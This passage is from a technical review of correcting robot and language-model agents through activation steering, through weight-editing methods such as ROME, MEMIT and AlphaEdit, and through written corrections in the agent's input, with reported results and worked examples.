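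The classifiers separated failure samples from success samples with an average AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.88. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failure sample a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success sample. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### RoboIRS in simulation and on a real robot

Lei and colleagues used up to ten successful and ten failed runs for each task. Their main test was LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with changed backgrounds or object positions. They needed both successes and failures, so they selected 15 tasks on which the policy π0.5 succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time. They left out changes to the instructions and to the objects' appearance, where the policy failed or succeeded almost every time. The results therefore apply to tasks that the policy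 already completes some of the time.

For each task, they tried five strengths from 0.03 to 0.20, with 20 runs each, and kept the best. They then measured success over 150 runs. The average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, with 12 of the 15 tasks improving and two getting slightly worse. The largest gain was on putting a bowl on a plate against a new background, where success rose from 32.7% to 96.7%.

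A push in a random direction gave 44.0%, so disturbing the activations is not enough. The difference of averages, applied at the same sites, reached 62.6%. The classifier's direction was only slightly better than this simpler method on average, and was worse on five tasks. Generating 16 candidate movements and choosing the one with the highest classifier score reached 58.6%, but took eight times as long per decision.

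The method also worked on Cosmos Policy, a world-action model with no separate action expert. The researchers steered the model's last layer, pushing all 196 lists of activations that encode the action. They tried two ways of converting the classifier's weights into a push and used whichever did better on each task. The average success rate across eight tasks rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

In tests on a real robot, π0.5 was fine-tuned on demonstrations with a clean background and then run with an altered one. Steering raised successes from 12 to 22 out of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 at pulling out a USB connector.

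The advertised 20 labelled runs per task don't include tuning. Testing five strengths with 20 runs each adds 100 runs in simulation, or 200 if the first sign turns out to be wrong. That is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it may take days, and somebody has to reset the scene each time.

### A sign that nobody could predict

The classifier's weights point toward failure, so if that direction caused failure, the right push would always be the opposite one, with s = −1. But Lei and colleagues had to find the sign by trial. They tested one sign and switched if success fell steadily as the push got stronger.

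For six of the 15 simulated tasks and both real-robot tasks, the researchers ended up pushing activations toward the classifier's failure side. These pushes produced three of the four largest gains in simulation, including a rise from 19.3% to 72.7% in success at putting milk in a basket.

A direction can predict failure without causing it. Suppose a robot activates a correcting movement whenever its arm strays. Failed runs would then contain more of this activity than successful ones, and a classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of failure. But the robot might need a stronger correction, so suppressing this activity might not help.

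Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction represents some factor that must be at the right level, so some tasks need more of it and others less. This fits the results, but it would fit almost any pattern of signs. Until someone identifies the factor, the only way to find the right sign for a new task is to test it on the robot.

The best sign for steering could also change during a run, and *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and selects the feature whose rises and falls best distinguish successful from failed runs. During a new run, the method compares the feature's recent history with those earlier runs. It steers only when there is enough history to judge and the pattern looks more like failure, using the positive or negative strength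 that it predicts will bring the pattern closest to success.

On eight simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 23.6% to 36.1%. With both checks removed, so that steering was always on, the rate was 22.4%, slightly worse than with no steering, so the whole gain came from knowing when to intervene. A person can also make that judgement. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, a 2026 study of navigation robots, an operator switched the steering on only after the robot had clearly gone wrong.

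Zhou and colleagues also retested COAST, using a version that draws only on successful runs. It changed average success by between −0.6 and +3.0 points in four simulated comparisons, and on real robots success fell from 31.1% to 21.1%. The retest was not a full replication, because Miao and colleagues got their best results on the household tasks with versions that also use failed runs. They had also tested an early, partly trained copy of π0.5 on those tasks, because the finished model rarely fails at them. Their largest gains may therefore be weak evidence of how much COAST would help a finished model.

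### Steering toward a named behaviour

Labels of success and failure aren't enough to tell what a direction means. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) started from meaning instead, looking for individual neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up". Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total. Researchers can translate that list into the words it makes more likely, so they need no example runs to find the direction. The team grouped neurons with related words and set those neurons' activations to a fixed value while the robot moved.

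In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons produced movements that were on average 28% larger than activating the "slow" ones. On a physical arm, activating the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and activating the "slow" ones gave the slowest predicted movements, but activating the "high" or "fast" ones gave much the same results as no intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast. They also note that a word is an imprecise guide to behaviour, because one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

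In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead choose the direction from measured behaviour. They train a linear probe to predict a feature, such as how high the robot will lift an object or which object it will take, and set a target range for that feature. If the probe's prediction is in the range, they change nothing. Otherwise they make the smallest change to the activations that brings the prediction to the nearest edge of the range, using the same formula as the smallest probe-guided edit. They repeat the check as the robot moves and new images arrive, so the size of the push depends on the robot's current state. A fixed push would shift every prediction by the same amount and leave some outside the range.

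They compared this with written prompts and with the neuron method of Häon and colleagues on a physical robot, with 50 runs for each entry:

| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Prompt | Neuron method | Probe-based control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

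The edit always brings the probe's reading into the target range, but the robot still held the mug by the rim in 26% of runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantee covers the reading, not the behaviour. Directly clipping the robot's movement commands also worked well for limiting how high it lifted an object, so editing the activations is most useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement.

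Although this method uses a probe, it does not correct a belief about the scene. "Will take the banana" describes what the robot is about to do, and the edit can change that choice without adding any information about bananas, forks or blenders.

### Steering toward what a clear camera would produce

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* comes closest to repairing perception. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) give a model the same scene and task twice, once normally and once with a disturbance such as a tilted camera or random noise in the image. The difference in activations therefore comes from the disturbance, not from the outcome of the run.

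The simplest way to use these pairs is to average the differences and add the result at a fixed strength. This can work very well, but the result is sensitive to the strength. For Cosmos Policy with a noisy camera, a strength of 0.1 raised average success from 27% to 67%. At 0.15 it was 33%, and at 0.2 the robot never succeeded.

Hong and colleagues built a feedback controller to avoid pushing too hard. It first compresses the activations x at each layer into a list z of 64 numbers, chosen to keep most of the difference between the clear and disturbed versions. The average difference in this smaller space is e, and dividing e by its length gives a unit vector v. The dot product v·z measures how far the current activations extend along v.

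The controller then compares this measurement with a target:

error = λ|e| − v·z

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, so the target is a multiple of the average gap between clear and disturbed activations, not the level recorded for this scene. A clear image may not produce exactly that target, so λ still needs tuning.

A push in one layer also changes the layers after it. To account for this, the researchers estimate how small changes travel through the network:

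δz_next ≈ A δz + B u

Here δz is the current deviation from the target, u is the push, and the matrices A and B describe how each affects the next layer. This treats the network as linear for small changes, and their measurements suggest the approximation is good.

The last step is to choose pushes that reduce the error without disturbing the network more than necessary. The controller minimises the total penalty on squared error and squared push across all layers, a standard problem in control theory called the linear quadratic regulator. Solving it backwards from the last layer gives a multiplier, or gain, for each layer. During a run, the controller pushes each layer's activations in the direction v by the gain times the current error.

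To see the trade-off, suppose the error is 4 and a push of u reduces it to 4 − u. If the controller penalises the remaining error and the push equally, it minimises (4 − u)² + u², which gives u = 2 and removes half the error. If the error is 0, the push is 0, whereas a fixed push would still have moved the activations. The penalty on pushing also rises for later movements in the planned sequence, so the controller's effect fades.

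Average success rates for Cosmos Policy, over five tasks with 30 runs each, were as follows:

| Disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | Feedback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Changed starting position of the gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Noisy camera | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

The fixed push did better against noise, but only at one strength. On another model, LingBot-VA, the fixed push reduced success with a noisy camera from 59% to 38%, while the controller reduced it only to 56%. Hong and colleagues could have predicted this without running the robot, because the model's clear and disturbed activations overlapped, leaving no clean direction to push along. Across models and tasks, gains were larger where the two kinds of activations were better separated.

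The gripper result belongs with the outcome-based methods. Many runs with a moved gripper still succeeded, so pushing activations away from all of those runs would have discouraged good behaviour. The researchers instead compared successful runs with failed ones.

Even the camera corrections are limited, because averaging over many pairs removes the details of each scene and keeps only what clear images have in common. The correction can make the model process a noisy image more as it would a clear one, but this helps only if the image still contains the fact the model missed.

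### Correcting an outcome and correcting a belief

In one of the RoboIRS tasks, the experimenters swapped the positions of some groceries and told the robot to put the alphabet soup in a basket. The robot frequently picked up the butter instead. Steering raised the success rate from 39.3% to 90.0%. It may have led the robot to represent the soup in its new place, or it may have simply moved the robot's reach away from the butter, and either would produce the same success rate.

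One result from Lei and colleagues favours the second explanation. They applied the same direction to another soup task, with a new background, in which the robot confused the soup with salad dressing. Success fell from 59% without steering to 46% with it. Better information about the soup's location should have helped in both tasks. The evidence is thin, though, because the scenes also differed in other ways and because a direction for putting a bowl on a plate did transfer, raising success from 62% to 86% in a second version of that task.

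*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows directly that different internal changes can have the same outcome. The experimenters placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to take one, and edited its activations so that it would reach for the other. This worked whether they changed the representation of the object's name, of what the camera saw, or of the location to reach for, so no one could tell from the arm's movement alone which they had changed.

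The same ambiguity remains when a person supplies the target. Gökmen and colleagues' method lets someone click on the correct object in the camera image, then combines directions whose effects on the gripper are known to move the gripper there. In simulated tests, where the simulator supplied the positions instead of a person, the method raised π0.5's success on 62 difficult tasks from 5.3% to 20.6%. In both cases, the target gives the correct object's location, but the edit uses it to move the gripper, and the model may still represent the wrong object as its goal.

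Researchers could test whether steering had corrected a belief by training a probe to read the soup's position and comparing its output before and after the push. They could also move the soup during a steered run and see whether the robot followed it. The studies of outcome-based steering above mostly report success rates instead.

Whether pushing activations toward those of successful runs is the right repair depends on the original fault. It may be right for robot models that act wrongly even though probes can read the scene correctly from their activations. If the robot has neglected an observation, the same push can hide the fault. For example, the robot may pick up the soup as intended, but its picture of the table is still wrong, and it may knock over the butter on the way to the basket.

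## The case for rewriting the facts stored in the weights

A person who corrects an agent through its activations has to do so again in every run. That is reasonable when the cause is temporary, such as mud on a sensor, but some errors recur because the agent starts every run with the same false expectation. Suppose a language-model agent plans routes for a delivery robot in an office building. Its training data described the east door as unlocked, but the owner has since locked it permanently. The agent will keep sending the robot to that door unless someone corrects it in each run. A single weight edit could replace the stored fact, and the agent would then need no observer, probe or reminder in its input to avoid this error.

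A false expectation can also make an agent neglect an observation. When the car controller put the chance of another car at 20%, a report of "car" raised it to 82%. If training had left it with an expectation of 0.1%, the same report would raise the probability only to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8%, and the controller would drive on. The fault lies in the expectation the controller starts with at every junction, since the sensor and the update rule both work. Correcting that expectation once would improve the response to every later report. The methods below replace named facts rather than probabilities, so they suit the locked door example better than this one.

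### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used a procedure called causal tracing to find where a language model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Then they added noise to the subject's name and restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last word-piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

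Most of this effect passed through the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Each block processes every word-piece separately, in two steps. It first turns the incoming activations into a long list of numbers, k, which acts as a key. It then multiplies k by a weight matrix W to produce a value, v = Wk, which is added to the network's running total. On this view, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value from which later layers can extract "in Seattle". Changing the fact means changing W so that the same key retrieves a different value.

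ROME computes the key k₁ by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. It finds the new value v₁ by gradient descent, searching for an output of the block that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes a phrase such as "Space Needle is a". The new weights W′ are then

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

The error, v₁ − Wk₁, is the gap between the new value and the one the old weights return. C, the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, summarises which keys the layer normally receives. It is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and kkᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of numbers in k. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is the error divided by a single number, chosen so that W′k₁ equals v₁ exactly. Of all the matrices that meet this condition,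 W′ changes the values of the other keys least, measured by the sum of squared errors.

For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C be the identity too, so that no direction is more common among the keys than any other. After the edit, W′ should return (2, 1) for the key (1, 1). W returns (1, 1), so the error is (1, 0). The divisor is 1 + 1 = 2, so Λ is (0.5, 0). The update adds (0.5, 0.5) to the first row of W and leaves the second unchanged, so W′ has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

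The key (1, 1) now returns (2, 1), as intended. The key (1, −1) still returns (1, −1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (1, 0), which used to return (1, 0), now returns (1.5, 0). In general, any key k receives this fraction of the correction:

(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

The fraction is one half for (1, 0). If (1, 1) stands for the east door and (1, 0) for the west door, an edit that marks the east door as locked also moves the stored value for the west door halfway to locked.

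The covariance can redirect this leak but can't remove it. Suppose ordinary text produces more keys along the first axis, so that C has 3 and 1 on its diagonal. The key (1, 0) then receives a quarter of the correction instead of half, and (0, 1) receives three quarters. ROME therefore shifts the damage towards keys that are rare in ordinary text. Wikipedia seldom mentions the doors of one office building, so C would probably give their keys little protection.

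Single edits worked well. When Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL one at a time, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old in 100% of cases, or 96.4% with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the correct answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before the edits. An edit works in one direction only. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris changes the model's answer about the tower but not its answer about Seattle's landmarks, which needs a separate edit. The edited model also made up details, such as crediting the physicist Pierre Curie with inventing the first vaccine after an edit changed his field to medicine.

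### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys in the columns of a matrix K₁ and the new values in the columns of V₁. The change to a layer's weights is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

ROME makes the edited weights return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises a combined error over new and old facts. C₀ is a multiple of the average kkᵀ for ordinary text, and a larger multiple gives more weight to old facts. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would make the key (1, 1) return about (1.67, 1), two thirds of the way to the target. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) so that no single layer has to change much.

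MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one operation. The model then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers applied ROME to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces MEMIT's compromise with a restriction on the update. It collects keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts to preserve and finds the directions along which those keys barely extend. It then multiplies the update by a projection matrix P, which removes everything outside those directions, so that the update adds nothing to the value of a preserved key. If (1, 0) is the only key to preserve in the example, P keeps only the second axis. Ignoring AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update,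 the new weights have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The key (1, 1) now returns (2, 1) and the value for (1, 0) is unchanged, but the value for (0, 1) changes by the full correction.

If the preserved keys covered both axes, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Real keys extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the keys extend very little along it, as measured by an eigenvalue below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate, and the free directions can run out.

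After AlphaEdit made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. But AlphaEdit also reduced how often the model preferred the correct answer about similar subjects, from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT reduced it further, to 51.6%, but AlphaEdit's drop was still considerable for a method designed to keep edits from affecting other facts.

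### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. Their edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at around the eighteenth layer, close to the layers that causal tracing had picked out. Both results are averages over many facts. For individual facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing did not predict the best layer to edit.

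Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what another adds. A successful edit may therefore override the old fact without removing it. For the same reason, a probe is a poor guide to where to edit the weights. If a probe finds "east door unlocked" in the activations of one layer, the weights that need changing may be elsewhere.

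### Facts without consequences

An agent that learns a door is locked has to combine that fact with what it knows about the building to find another route. Tests of ripple effects measure something similar by checking whether an edit also changes the answers that depend on the edited fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, using Qwen3-32B, which can reason step by step before it answers. They changed facts such as the names of company heads, using invented people whom the model could not already know. For example, if an edit makes Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's, the model should be able to give the slogan of the company Sterling leads.

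Asked directly about the edited facts, the model gave the new answer in 90–97% of cases after editing with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The other scores were much lower:

| Method | Rephrased question, immediate answer | Original question, reasoning first | Dependent question, immediate answer | Dependent question, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 9.6% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
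| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Training on dependent questions | 99.4% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% |

The second column of figures is the most worrying for agents, because many of them reason in words before they act. The model had answered the same question almost perfectly without reasoning. The drop probably occurs because these methods choose the new value to make the right answer come immediately after a set prompt, and reasoning puts many other words in between. The scores cover only the answers, so we can't tell from them whether the new fact was absent from the model's internal belief while it reasoned, or present but unused.

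The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, which also changes the weights. They write a short background story around each new fact and generate questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its input. They then train a second copy, usually without the story in its input, to match those answers. Even simple fine-tuning on rephrased questions about the new facts reached 86.5% on the dependent questions. So the weights can hold a fact in a usable form, and the failure comes from methods that store it as a single key and value.

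A model can use an implanted fact and still abandon it when it reasons. In a second test, Gao and colleagues taught the model implausible facts. After training on final answers alone, it correctly answered 89.0% of the questions that depended on these facts when it didn't reason, but 43.6% when it did. In one case it recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled this "fictional" as it reasoned, and went back to what it had learned before. Training on written reasoning as well as answers raised the score with reasoning to 83.0%. "This door is always locked" is a plausible fact, so it should be easier to implant than Thaw's marriage, unless the agent strongly expects the door to be open, which is the expectation the edit is meant to correct.

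*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) examines AlphaEdit and two newer methods for what it calls surface compliance, where an edit changes a model's answers without changing what it has learned. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, calling this way of editing "rote memorization".

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) supports the same conclusion. On a benchmark of ripple effects, AlphaEdit scored 98% on the edited facts, 48% on carrying the edits over to other questions and 29% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged. ROME and MEMIT scored below 1% on all three. Because they failed even on the edited facts, their scores probably reflect damage from making many edits in sequence and are weak evidence about ripple effects.

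### Damage from repeated edits

Corrections to a working agent would arrive a few at a time over months, which damages the model more than making them in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. Both methods steadily changed answers about neighbouring facts and erased some earlier edits, although MEMIT erased only about a third as many as ROME.

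AlphaEdit was meant to solve this problem, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, checked how far it does. They reproduced its edit scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. These are the shares of edited facts for which each model preferred the new answer to the old:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
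| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares two answers, so chance is 50%. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored at chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free space had filled up, but this doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered, and they leave open whether the recovery is real. General ability also declined. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

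The number of edits a model can take varies widely between studies. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit broke down after 2,000 edits on a version of Llama 3. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with AlphaEdit, and the model's MMLU score fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MEMIT lowered the same model's score only to 60.5%, but it reduced Mistral's to chance. Anand estimated the key covariance from a fifth of the usual number of samples, which may have weakened both methods. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the published results which combinations of method and model would fail.

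The usual tests may not reveal the failure either. Anand's ruined models still had a 100% success rate on the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models wrote incoherent text even though their edit scores matched the original paper. They traced part of the problem to a faulty function in the published code, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models' text, and they could not determine why. An agent that acts by writing commands needs to write coherent text, so a high edit score doesn't show that it can still do its job.

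The developers of these methods have a reply. Liu and colleagues point out that a single batch of 10,000 edits leaves the model working, at least as measured by edit success and a test of classifying sentiment. They therefore designed a sequential update that gives the same result as the batch. With its terms collected, it is

W′ = W + λ(v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new key and value, λ sets how much each edit counts, and A is a running sum of kkᵀ over the original keys and all edits so far, including the new one. This has the form of recursive least squares, a standard way of updating a fit as data arrive. Each step corrects only the error left by the current weights, and A summarizes the earlier keys without storing each one. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the weights stays under a fixed limit however many edits arrive. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits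 for methods like MEMIT that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods like AlphaEdit that account for them.

This addresses the problem of accumulation well, although rounding errors can still build up over many steps. It does not help the model work out what follows from an edited fact. Gao and colleagues made their edits in one batch, and the edited facts were still almost useless for answering other questions.

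### Standing facts and momentary ones

"A car is at the junction now" is true for only a few seconds, so it doesn't belong in the weights. Storing it there would take one edit when the car arrived and another when it left. At one car a minute, that is 120 edits an hour, and the controller would pass 1,000 edits in a little over eight hours. ROME also has no natural way to represent "now", because it computes its key from the subject's name, and a junction's name is the same whether or not a car is there.

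"This door is always locked" is a better candidate because it stays true for months, concerns one object, and would lead to repeated mistakes if the agent got it wrong. The door still needs a name that the network can tell apart from the names of other doors, or the edit will affect them too, as it did the key (1, 0). A robot that knows the door only from camera images has no subject name from which to compute a key, so someone would have to find another way to pick out that door alone.

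None of these studies used an edited model to control an agent in an environment. They tested answers to questions, mostly about people, places and companies, and Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate spatial knowledge. Researchers have fine-tuned robots' weights, as in the comparison with COAST, but that trains movements and does not replace a single fact. A direct test would edit "the east door is locked" into a navigating agent's weights and send the agent to destinations on both sides of the door. The agent should take a detour when the door is in the way and keep using the other doors as before.

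The test should also include a day when someone unlocks the door. The agent then has to rely on what it observes rather than what its weights contain, and Anand's main finding is that repeated editing damages this kind of judgement. He tested models on facts that had not been edited, giving them documents that contradicted what their weights contained. When a model received a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one together, its accuracy was 59.2% before editing and 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits. General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop, because random changes to the weights harmed its judgement of documents less than MEMIT did, even though they cut its MMLU score to 37% and MEMIT left it at 60.5%.

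A cautious form of fine-tuning had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy to 47.1% without changing the MMLU score. This is a problem for Gao and colleagues' training method, which uses the same kind of fine-tuning. They found no side effects with MMLU, but MMLU would not have revealed this one. Reading a document is different from looking at a door, so the damage may not carry over to perception. If it does, writing each standing fact into an agent's weights could make the agent slightly worse at noticing when another fact has changed.

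Some recent methods avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) keep a list of edited names and train a small network to produce new activations for them. The method swaps in those activations when a listed name appears in the input, and otherwise the original model runs as usual. The correction lasts like a weight edit, but removing the name from the list switches it off. The team reports 10,000 simultaneous edits with little loss of general ability. Jung and colleagues instead store each edit as a sentence, which their system adds to the input when a question needs it. This method scored 96% for carrying edits over to other questions, on the same ripple-effect benchmark where AlphaEdit scored 48%.

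## The case for telling the agent in words

An agent that reads text can be corrected through its input. If a household agent has overlooked a knife on the table, someone can add the sentence "There is a knife on the table." Nobody has to train a probe, choose a layer or tune an edit strength, and the method works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't access. Anyone can also read the correction and check it. For such an agent, an internal edit is worth the extra work only if it works better than adding a sentence to the input.

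Most comparisons favour telling a model something in words over editing its activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reviews several and concludes that prompting remains a strong baseline. Prompting often shifts a model's behaviour with less harm to output quality than steering does, particularly when the aim is to insert a concept. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tested both methods on an agent in a grid world. When reasoning the agent had written for one decision was placed before another, its action followed the transplanted text, whereas edits to its activations gave only limited control.

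Two results described above are evidence against telling the agent in words. In GPT-J, REMEDI worked better than a written sentence, and on a robot arm, probe-based control worked better than a written prompt. But GPT-J had no training in following instructions, and the robot prompts stated a preference about how to act rather than a missing fact.

### Agents that ignore what they have read

An agent does not always update its belief when a fact appears in its input, as with the overlooked knife. That example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore by reading and writing text. Wang and colleagues counted the ALFWorld runs in which an agent neglected an observation. Agents trained to imitate expert runs did so in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones. The figures were similar for agents trained by reinforcement learning, at 70% and 7%, but were 20% and 10% for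 a model with no such training. Neglect probably causes many of these failures, although failed runs may also last longer and so give agents more chances to neglect something.

To measure what an agent takes to be true, Wang and colleagues add a question such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to its history. They then compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history, so they subtract the same comparison with an empty history:

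β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history, q is the question and ℓ is the score. They flip the sign of β when the true answer is no, so a positive result means the model leans towards the truth. Suppose the question is whether the key is in the box, and "yes" scores 0.5 less than "no" with the history and 0.3 less without it. Then β is −0.2, so if the key is in the box, the agent's belief is wrong.

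This method reads the model's answers, whereas the probes described so far read its activations. The two can disagree, and Sobotka and colleagues compare them in strategic games. Wang and colleagues checked the answers against the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The answers matched 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". The answers therefore predict the agent's reasoning well, even if its activations encode something different.

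The researchers then collected 100 cases in which a trained agent's reasoning neglected a new observation, and asked about the neglected fact at three moments. Before the agent's last action, the value was near zero, so the agent leaned neither way. After the action but before its result, the value was clearly negative. After the result, it rose slightly but stayed below zero.

The value at the end is negative partly because they picked moments when the agent's reasoning ignored the observation, and the questions predict that reasoning. The earlier drop is more informative. The agent formed a wrong expectation as soon as it acted, and the observation then did not correct it. They call this pattern belief inertia.

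When Wang and colleagues cut the history to its last two turns, which included the critical observation, 95% of the cases still showed the error. This suggests that most of the neglect isn't caused by a single line getting lost in a long history.

### Adding the true state to the history

To test whether the wrong belief caused the wrong action, Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state of the environment to the end of the history. The belief value became positive for both kinds of trained agent, and their success rates on these cases rose markedly. The researchers call this a belief intervention, but they corrected the agent's input text, and its belief changed when it read the correction.

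The description could also include facts missing from the neglected observation, and it stated the relevant fact plainly just before the decision. Either could have helped the agent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from correcting the one belief. A tighter test would repeat only the neglected observation and use an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control.

Even so, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct an agent in words. These agents had ignored a fact when it arrived as the result of an action but used it when it came as a statement about the world, so the way it reached them must have mattered.

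### Estimate, verify, update

Since a neglected observation is already in the input, Wang and colleagues have the agent write the correction itself, using a method called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). At each step the model π writes four pieces of text:

(E, V, B′, a′) ~ π(· | B, a, o)

E is what the agent expected its last action a to reveal, and V compares this with the actual observation o. B′ is a new summary of the situation, which replaces the old summary B, and a′ is the next action. The inputs are the same as in the belief update b′ = SE(b, a, o), with sentences in place of probabilities. In one example, the agent goes to a coffee table expecting to find a knife, reads that one is there, and adds it to its summary.

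Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction made before the agent processes the observation. But their formula and their prompt both give the model the observation first, so the observation may influence the estimate. The useful part may be the written comparison of the two, which makes it harder for the agent to overlook a surprise.

They tested EVU on ALFWorld, on a second household simulator and on ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments in text form. These results show the range:

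| Agent | Tasks | Success without EVU | Success with EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action (ReAct) | ALFWorld, seen | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no written reasoning | ScienceWorld, seen | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | ALFWorld, unseen | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation of expert runs | ScienceWorld, unseen | 13.7% | 45.3% |

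"Seen" tasks use scenarios that also occur in the training data. The first row covers 140 tasks, so the improvement is one extra success. The third row covers 134 tasks, and the improvement is about 11 extra successes. On average, EVU added 3.3 percentage points for models that were only prompted to use it and 10.4 for models trained to use it. The trained models were small, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, and had more room to improve. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much EVU would help a current frontier model that already reasons at length.

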